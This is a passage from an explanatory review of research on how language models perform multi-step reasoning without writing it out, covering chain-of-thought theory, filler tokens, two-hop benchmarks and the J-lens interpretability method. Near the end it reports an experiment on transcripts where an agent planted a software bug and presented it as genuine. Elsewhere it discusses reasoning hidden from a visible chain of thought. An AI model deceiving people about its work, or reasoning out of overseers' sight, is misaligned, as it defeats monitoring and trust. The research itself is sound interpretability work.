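The prompts in these localisation experiments mostly required a single fact. Many questions require two or more, with the result of one step used in the next. A model can write the first result in a chain of thought and read it back, but without one it has to finish within a fixed number of layers. Researchers have worked out mathematically the limit this imposes.

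### What writing adds to a transformer

Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers computed, so layer 3 cannot use a result from layer 20. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the new token enters at the first layer and passes through every layer again.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps. Let $n$ be the length of the prompt and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model generates before it answers. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. They proved that

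$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\left(t(n)^2 + n^2\right)$$

Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. A transformer that generates $t$ tokens can therefore do anything the machine does in $t$ steps, and the machine needs at most roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps to do what the transformer does. Together with earlier results, this gives a scale:

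| Tokens generated before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states through the prompt |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

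$\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of simple gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives an example of a problem that is probably outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The problem amounts to tracking five cups through a long list of shuffles. A model that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle has an easy task at each step, but a model that answers at once cannot solve the problem for lists of every length, even with ideal weights, if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than a related class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Complexity theorists generally assume that it is, but nobody has proved it.

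The theorem also assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof that writing helps uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. It shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

These limits apply as a problem grows. A two-hop question takes two look-ups however long the prompt is, so the theorem does not rule out a model with dozens of layers answering it without writing the intermediate step. If models fail at such questions, the cause must be something else, such as how training arranged their knowledge.

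### Dots in place of words

The tokens that extend what a model can compute don't have to be words. In the proofs, they record the state of a Turing machine, and any code would work if later steps could decode it.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, studied a more extreme case, in which the tokens carry no information. They trained a tiny transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The numbers 73, 12 and 25 qualify, because 7 + 1 + 2 and 3 + 2 + 5 both make 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots between the list and the answer, but failed without the dots, even with five times as many training steps. On a related task about pairs of numbers, it reached 94% with dots.

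The dots help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. At one dot, the model can add one pair of numbers and, in the next layer, look for a third number that completes the sum. At the token before the answer, the model then checks whether it found a match at any dot.

But a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer. Filler lets a model do more work in parallel without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues point out that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens still cannot solve problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, such as the five-cup problem.

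The tiny model was also hard to train. It learned to use the dots only when its training data included written solutions whose steps did not depend on one another, which is rare in ordinary reasoning. Filler had not helped commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, and Pfau and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to benefit from it. More recent models do benefit from filler without special training.

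### Early work on two-hop questions

Completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires a model to connect the song to Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and then connect him to his mother. To test whether a model takes the middle step, researchers look for Stevie Wonder in its hidden states with a readout such as the logit lens. They can then patch in the state for another singer and see whether the answer changes to that singer's mother.

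*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the first results. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues found that models identified the bridge entity on prompts like this one, but there was weaker evidence that they then used it for the other look-up. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues found that models identified the bridge entity in early layers and got from it to the answer in later ones. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model apparently had both facts but identified the bridge entity too late, when few of the layers that could use it remained.

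*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that format may be a problem as well as timing. Layers represent things differently, so a bridge entity retrieved by one look-up may not be in the form the next look-up needs. A looped model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, combined facts reliably once the formats matched.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), first released as "the two-hop curse", used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned these facts through fine-tuning. Without writing the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Those successes are unusually clear evidence of an unwritten step, because the models could not have seen the combination before. The failures are harder to interpret, since facts learned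 during brief fine-tuning may be stored differently from facts learned throughout training.

### How far current models get

A model can answer a two-hop question about real facts without taking two steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name often appears near "United States", so a model could answer correctly without knowing her birth year. The researchers therefore dropped every question whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text.

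*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, has a weaker version of this control. It uses chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" It excludes any chain in which Wikidata directly links two items that are not neighbours in the chain. The researchers tested each model only on chains for which it could answer every one-step question separately. The models were large open ones from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off.

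The models answered only 37–64% of the two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. On questions with four or more steps, accuracy was at most 12%. Even the two-step figures may be too high, because two things can appear together in many texts without being linked in Wikidata.

Models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced all the names with invented ones and mixed in 16 decoy chains. Every model then got 100% of the two-step questions and at least 94% of the three-step ones right, but accuracy fell to between 4% and 29% at six steps. Putting the facts in the prompt makes the task somewhat easier, since the right answer is always there to copy. But the gap at two steps is so large that the difficulty must lie mostly in getting facts out of the weights and into a chain, rather than in chaining itself.

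When the prompt gave the same facts with real names, accuracy at six steps rose to 36–71%. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models using both the prompt and their memory. But real names also allow the shortcuts that the invented names were meant to prevent, because a model could choose the chain whose last item seems to belong with the first.

Smaller models may struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts that gave three people's birth years, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three other people, and asked when one of the second three was born. No model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. Even a two-step inference from facts in the prompt seems to require more training than this.

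None of these figures comes from the strongest closed models, which may well do better. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested some closed models in 2026 on questions about real facts. Brauer and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of his three-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought, and 34% when he added 300 tokens of counting before the answer.

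### Watching the steps happen

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is the best-known attempt to find out how a model reached its correct answers, which a success rate doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks from features, components that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a single prompt and how much each contributed to later ones.

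For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two steps. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. This is better evidence than the graph alone because the swap altered the real model.

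Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to "Dallas" when it did. The substitute model also doesn't reproduce the original exactly, which leaves part of each graph unexplained. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The steps may not always occur in the expected order either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that models resolve the bridge entity in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. The *MicroLens* results on Gemma also give some reason to doubt it, since the capital was often readable in the same layer as the country or an earlier one.

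### What a model computes over filler

Brauer and colleagues looked for hidden reasoning steps in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for chains of thought. They placed filler (dots, counting or the alphabet) between the question and the answer. Each table cell gives accuracy without filler, then with it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
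|---|---|---|---|
| One fact and a sum | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts and a sum | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two-hop question about a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations in the prompt | A chain of made-up variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Such gains don't prove that a model uses the filler to work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) stopped the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, so the model could not have used them to work on it. Qwen3-235B still multiplied four-digit numbers better with filler than without. The extra tokens may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention.

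In addition to the gains, Brauer and colleagues report logit lens evidence from DeepSeek V3 as it added two numbers it had to recall. The first number appeared over the early dots, the other over later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers still appeared but the correct sum did not. This suggests that a model can recall facts internally and still fail to combine them.

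They then tested whether the model uses what is stored at the dots. They ran it on pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact, and copied what later tokens read from the dots in one run into the other. Before the copying, the correct answer to the question they copied from ranked about 96th among the model's options. Afterwards it ranked about 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

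The effect also depended on which dots were copied. In the task with two facts, copying the 12 dots where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all the dots, while copying the other 41 had little effect. This is better evidence than a probe alone could give, since it shows that changing the number matters in the same places where the number is readable. But most transplants did not produce a full swap, so the model also draws on information from elsewhere.

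Each hidden step in these tasks was a number, a chemical element or a city, so it was easy to recognise. The logit lens decoded these steps well, which suggests that at least part of this unwritten reasoning takes a form close to words. However, the experimenters chose tasks with nameable steps and would have missed steps of any other kind.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Some researchers train models to skip the written steps. The best-known method, Coconut, feeds the model's last hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token, so the model can build on earlier results much as it does when it writes. Training starts with written chains of thought and gradually replaces them with these hidden steps. A related method, CODI, trains a model's hidden steps to match the states that written reasoning produces.

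Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, compared both with ordinary written reasoning and with their own method, PLaT. In PLaT, one part of the model produces a series of hidden vectors, and another turns each vector into a few tokens of text. These are the shares of questions that each method answered correctly with one attempt:

| Test and base model | Written chain | Coconut | CODI | PLaT |
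|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, GPT-2 | 35.3% | 32.9% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| School maths, Llama 1B | 50.0% | 27.5% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| School maths, Llama 3B | 58.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 39.9% |
| Competition maths, Llama 1B | 16.2% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% |

CODI slightly outperformed written reasoning on school maths in the two smaller models, but not in the largest one. On competition problems, it did less than half as well as written reasoning. All of these models are very small by current standards. PLaT did better when it could make many attempts. With 128 attempts per question on school maths, Llama 1B produced at least one correct answer for 80.6% of questions using PLaT, compared with 72.4% using CODI and 93.2% using written reasoning.

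Unlike the other evidence, PLaT guarantees that earlier written steps cannot influence the answer. The text it produces never goes back into the part that plans, and each piece of text depends only on its own vector. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the text accurately describes what the vectors do. Written solutions still shape the reasoning, because training rewards each vector for reproducing a piece of one.

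Invented tokens have come closer to matching written reasoning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 new tokens with no meaning and trained the models to produce up to 128 of these tokens before answering. At first, the models wrote a chain of thought but could use only the new tokens when answering, so they learned to put the chain's content into the tokens. Later training removed the written chain and used reinforcement learning to improve the token sequences.

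On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, Qwen3-8B then scored 90.8% with an average of 144 tokens per question. After comparable training on written reasoning, it scored 92.6% with an average of 1,671 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were 50.5% and 51.5%, respectively.

These token counts include the final response, which is in ordinary language. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model generated 3,438 tokens per question, of which at most 128 could be invented ones. The remaining 3,300 or more were ordinary tokens and presumably included a good deal of working, so the AIME result is poor evidence that the model can reason without words.

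Ramji and colleagues shuffled the invented tokens to test whether they contribute to the model's answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the order of the tokens matters. Cutting the sequence off after 32 tokens reduced accuracy to 84.6%. But a model may do worse on a scrambled sequence only because it is unfamiliar, and most of the correct answers stayed correct after shuffling. A more direct test would copy the tokens from one problem into another and check whether the answer changed accordingly, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots.

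Huginn-3.5B differs because its training included no examples of good hidden steps. It starts from random noise and passes its hidden states through the same block of layers, 32 times by default, before it produces any text. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier to predict from these states whether the answer would be correct. The classifier's AUC was close to 1 on school maths and about 0.8 on programming problems.

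Du and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among several runs on the same problem, and this improved accuracy. A measure of difficulty alone could not have done that, so recognising easy problems can explain at most part of the classifier's performance. The result shows that the states carry information about success. Because they selected whole runs and did not alter individual steps, we can't tell from it what any one state contributes to the answer.

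## Inner representations the model can and cannot put into words

The hidden steps that researchers have decoded most convincingly, such as "Texas" or the atomic number of carbon, all have names. So a model that skips the written steps may still rely on something like unspoken words. To test this, researchers need a way to separate the part of a hidden state that represents words the model could say from the rest of the state.

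Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed one, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The title refers to a theory of consciousness, but they test only what the representations do and take no position on whether models experience anything.

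### Three ways to turn a hidden state into words

The logit lens applies the model's final steps (normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$) to a state from a middle layer. This works if all layers represent information in the same coordinates. That is nearly true of the late layers, but in earlier layers the logit lens often produces meaningless fragments.

The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers by training a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. But a map trained this way learns to predict the answer from early clues. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on questions with a hidden step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of the step.

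The J-lens also uses one linear map per layer, but it derives the map from cause and effect. Suppose an experimenter nudges $h_{\ell,t}$, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, by a small vector $\delta$. The later layers carry the nudge forward, and the final-layer states change at that token and at later tokens $t'$. For a small nudge, the change is approximately a matrix times the nudge:

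$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

This matrix is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. The J-lens averages the Jacobian over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

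To read a new state, one applies this average and then the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts makes the readout a list of words the model *could* say. A Jacobian from a single text would mix a state's general tendency to make the model say a word with its particular role in that text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, for example, a nudge towards "spider" might raise the score of "8" more than the score of "spider". In a text about gardening, it might raise "web". These effects differ from text to text, so averaging shrinks them but preserves the tendency to make "spider" more likely, now or later.

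One prompt required the model to get from the idea of a colour to Mars and then to "red". The J-lens showed all three in order. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the model's depth, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. The J-lens recovered the hidden steps best on all six sets of prompts where those steps were known, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the hidden step changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

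The J-lens's output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it shows the next word the model will write. The experiments therefore concentrate on layers 38 to 92.

### Defining the J-space

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these directions one could build practically any hidden state. To avoid this, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, and only in positive amounts:

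$$h = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i + r, \qquad c_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for token $i$, $S$ is the chosen set of at most $k$ tokens, and $r$ is the part of the state that their directions leave unexplained. The J-space is the set of states for which $r$ is zero. Any other state has a J-space part, which is the closest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

The limit $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, but the experimenters rarely set it above 25. In the middle layers, using more than 25 directions typically improved the approximation no more than adding random ones. The J-space part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the hidden states.

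Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since the word "shark" may activate the directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" together. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once across all the layers, and one or two at any single layer.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space has no neurons of its own. It is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so one could not cut it out of the model. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, which predicts dedicated neurons in the brain.

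### From spider to ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" names no animal. Sonnet 4.5 completes it with "8", and in the middle layers the J-lens shows "spider". To find out whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". They put the directions for the two words side by side in a matrix $V$, measured how much of each the hidden state contained, and swapped the amounts:

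$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ accounts for overlap between the two directions, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Suppose, for example, that the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Then $c = (5, 1)$ and $\sigma(c) = (1, 5)$, so the procedure subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. After the swap at every token, the model's top answer was "6".

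Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" instead contained a small component for "8", and the one for "ant" a small component for "6", swapping the animals could have altered the answer directly, but then both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

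Across 50 two-hop questions, swapping in a random item from the same category produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swaps also changed a planned rhyme in a poem, and swaps using English words changed an answer in Chinese.

These hidden words can be unrelated to what the model is writing. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 "in its head". The copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation, but partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

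### How much the word-like part contributes

The spider experiment shows that the model uses the J-lens direction, but other parts of its representation of a spider might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept representations without using the J-lens, split each into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped the parts separately.

They did this first for verbal reports. To represent a concept, they took the hidden state just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. They counted a swap as successful if it moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers.

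For unspoken steps, they used 90 two-hop questions. They represented each step by averaging the hidden states from prompts that hinted at it in different ways, again subtracting a general average. The J-space part of these representations held 10–15% of the variance. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to match the new step.

| What the experimenters swapped | Success in changing a report | Success in changing a two-hop answer |
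|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so some of the difference in reports is expected. The experimenters also scaled both parts to the same size, although in the concept itself the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space part. The 59% and 5% therefore don't show how much each part normally contributes. But the scaling doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength in a related experiment, where the model had to report a concept that the experimenters had injected into its hidden states.

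The two-hop questions provide better evidence because the model never has to say the hidden step. As the last row shows, preventing later layers from turning the remainder back into word directions cut its success rate from 28% to 6%. Sonnet 4.5 apparently can use an inferred step to look up another fact only when that step is in a word-like form, even though most of its representation of the step has some other form.

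### One country, many facts

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses a different representation of France for each kind of question about it. They replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia, which suggests that the model used a shared representation for all three questions.

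The experimenters repeated the test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At the original strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but none of the 48 with numbers, though some number trials succeeded at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word's direction was weak before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that does not line up with the number words.

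The success with countries suggests that many stored links can start from the same word-like representation, but it does not show how those links are stored. The direction for "China" may act as an address that the weights map to "Beijing", and the link between them could be stored in a form that is not word-like even if the direction is.

The weights seem suited to this arrangement. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also found a group of attention heads, 1% of those in the J-space's layers, that copy J-space content from one token to another. Switching off the whole group cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, it changed the model's top prediction for the next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for switching off random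 heads.

### Information used without words

A model can use information that never enters the J-space, or that enters it without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with a question and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and still detected when the experimenters had inserted a French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

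"Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the hidden states in all four tasks, so a successful readout did not show that the task depended on it. The swap did not change the passage, so the model could presumably still get the language from the passage when it continued the text. But the passage was just as available when the model had to name the language, and in that task it named the swapped-in language.

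Line length is a clearer case of a model using information without putting it into words. To continue a text whose lines are roughly equal in width, a model must keep some count of characters so it knows where to break each line. While Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the line. When the experimenters asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. Across 11 passages, the model could put the count into words when a question required it, but it used a copy held elsewhere to break lines.

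The two kinds of representation can even conflict. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose strongly in the J-lens readout. But with the J-space removed from its input, a probe for the code's real language hardly changed its output, though it did respond to real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" ranked far down the J-lens list.

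Some calculations also happen partly outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was given "(4+17)*2+7=", swapping the intermediate result "21" for "63" moved its answer towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Swapping the original "4" or "17" had almost no effect. The first sum therefore seems to take place outside the J-space, which receives only the result. This fits an earlier finding, which Dehaene and colleagues mention, that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it actually added them.

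It is less clear whether knowledge of the world exists in this unspoken form. When Gurnee and colleagues broke hidden states down into features, those least aligned with the J-space mostly handled grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But there must be more than that outside the J-space, because more than 90% of the representation of an ordinary concept also lies outside it. Nobody has fully described what that part of the representation contains.

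### Removing the inner words

Gurnee and colleagues tested what a model can do without the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt hidden reasoning rather than the model's output. The light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different numbers of layers.

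Heavy removal brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero, but most predictions on ordinary text were much less affected. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

A set of 14 tasks showed a similar contrast:

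| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with heavy removal | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, grammatical acceptability (CoLA) |
| Scores well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia (TriviaQA), analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a Caesar cipher |
| Much smaller loss with a chain of thought than without | School maths problems (GSM8K) |

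Gurnee and colleagues think that written steps helped with the maths problems because the model wrote down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. This is probably right, and it would mean that a model can replace inner words with written ones. But the procedure also favours written reasoning, because it exempts the model's likely next tokens. "21" is exempt when the model is about to write it as an intermediate result, but not when the model answers directly and "21" is only a hidden step.

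### Recognising a fact and producing it

The results on factual questions are hard to reconcile. Gurnee and colleagues class one-step recall as an automatic task that does not need the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likewise says that recalling simple facts does not involve it. The MMLU result supports this claim, but the large drop on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test without multiple-choice answers, does not.

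Recognising a fact may depend less on the J-space than producing it does. A model given four options only has to select the one that fits. Gekhman et al. and Calderon et al. had already found that models can recognise answers they fail to produce.

The other tasks fit this explanation fairly well. In all five tasks where performance survived removal, the answer was in the prompt or came from a small set of labels such as "positive" and "negative". In the seven where performance fell most, the model had to produce an answer that the prompt did not supply. SQuAD and TriviaQA illustrate the difference, since both require short factual answers but only SQuAD provides a passage containing them. Translation is some evidence against the idea that only unpractised tasks need the J-space, because a large model has presumably seen a lot of translation in training.

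Trivia questions may also contain hidden steps. To answer "Which river runs through the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics?", for example, a model may need to identify Paris first. If many TriviaQA questions are like this, the drop could reflect the same weakness as the collapse on two-hop questions.

The procedure may also delete the answer itself. Suppose a model has begun to represent "Canberra" by the end of a question, a few tokens before it replies. "Canberra" is not yet a likely next token, so the procedure may remove it. In a multiple-choice question, the model could get "Canberra" again from the list of options.

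Asking the same questions with and without options would help separate these explanations, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no such comparison.

Another experiment suggests that a model can work out what a text describes without the J-space but still needs the J-space to name it. Sonnet 4.5 read descriptions such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then had to name the country. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected its answers, but removing it from the later ones made "France" less likely. When the task was to name any *other* country, removing the direction from the earlier layers made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The early word-like representation seems to help the model more with avoiding the name than with finding it.

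Another difficulty is that the France-to-China swaps within the J-space usually changed how the model completed "The capital of France is," even though this recall takes a single step. If simple recall didn't involve the J-space, the swap should have had no effect. The model may have two routes to the fact, as Hochman and colleagues found for many facts in other models. The rest of the hidden state might still lead to Paris when "France" is removed, but the word-like signal might override it when "China" replaces "France." The J-space could then direct simple recall without being necessary for it.

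### What a lens made of words can miss

The J-lens has a direction only for concepts that fit into a single token. "Photosynthesis" takes several, so the J-lens can show at most "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly fixed this with the template lens, which they built by averaging the model's hidden states just before it would say each of about 12,700 common words. The template lens could read "photosynthesis", and using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. On questions with an unstated intermediate step of up to four tokens, the J-lens did worse as the step grew longer, while the template lens stayed about as accurate. Some of the J-lens's failures therefore came from its limited vocabulary rather than from the model. But the template lens sometimes shows an answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

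A list of words also leaves out how they relate. If "Paris", "France" and "capital" are all active, the readout is the same whether the model represents Paris being the capital of France as a fact or as an open question. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may organise its concepts into relations or roles that the J-lens cannot detect. This is a serious limit when looking for knowledge, because a fact includes how things are related.

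A more basic objection is that the method can find only words, so it cannot show that everything a model reasons with is word-like. Gurnee and colleagues accept this and suspect that the J-space is only part of a larger system. In some layers, the features most closely aligned with the J-space were amplified even more than the J-lens directions, which suggests that the single-token directions only approximate the ones the model uses.

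The starting point at layer 38 is probably not an artefact of the method, though. The experimenters fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names and measured its response without the J-lens. The hidden state varied smoothly with the blend in early layers, but from about layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. In their first draft, Dehaene and colleagues had asked for evidence of such an all-or-nothing response. They acknowledge the later results but consider the matter not yet fully demonstrated.

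A training experiment provides some evidence of a link between words and silent processing. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and needed to report its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the bug as genuine, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back up to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. Learning to write these reflections apparently changed the model's behavior even when it wasn't asked to reflect, mostly through word-like representations.

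### Results on other models

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers and models. In a commentary published alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The J-lens also produced readable intermediate steps in Gemma-3-4B-it, the small model that *MicroLens* examined.

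The J-lens did less well in an informal test on two versions of GPT-2 (124 million and 355 million parameters), where the logit lens predicted the model's next token better at 33 of the 34 layers tested. The experimenter used only 60 test prompts and built the J-lens from at most 150 texts, compared with 1,000 in the original study. The small number of texts may not explain this result, because in Sonnet 4.5 a J-lens built from only ten texts found hidden steps better than the other lenses did.

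A bigger problem is that the GPT-2 test measured how well the lenses predict upcoming tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the best at revealing hidden steps. The GPT-2 test also covered the next five tokens, which is closer to what the J-lens is for, and the J-lens did worse there too. But the test included no questions with a known hidden step and no swaps, so it cannot show whether GPT-2 has anything like a J-space. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and leave open whether smaller ones have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one or none.

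## The same fact in different languages

Most of the experiments so far used English prompts, so they cannot show whether a model stores the capital of Canada once or separately for each language. If it stores the fact once, in a language-neutral form, a model that learned the capital from French text should be able to name it in Korean. An edit that changes the capital to Toronto in English should also change it in Arabic, and deleting the fact through Turkish prompts should delete it in Chinese.

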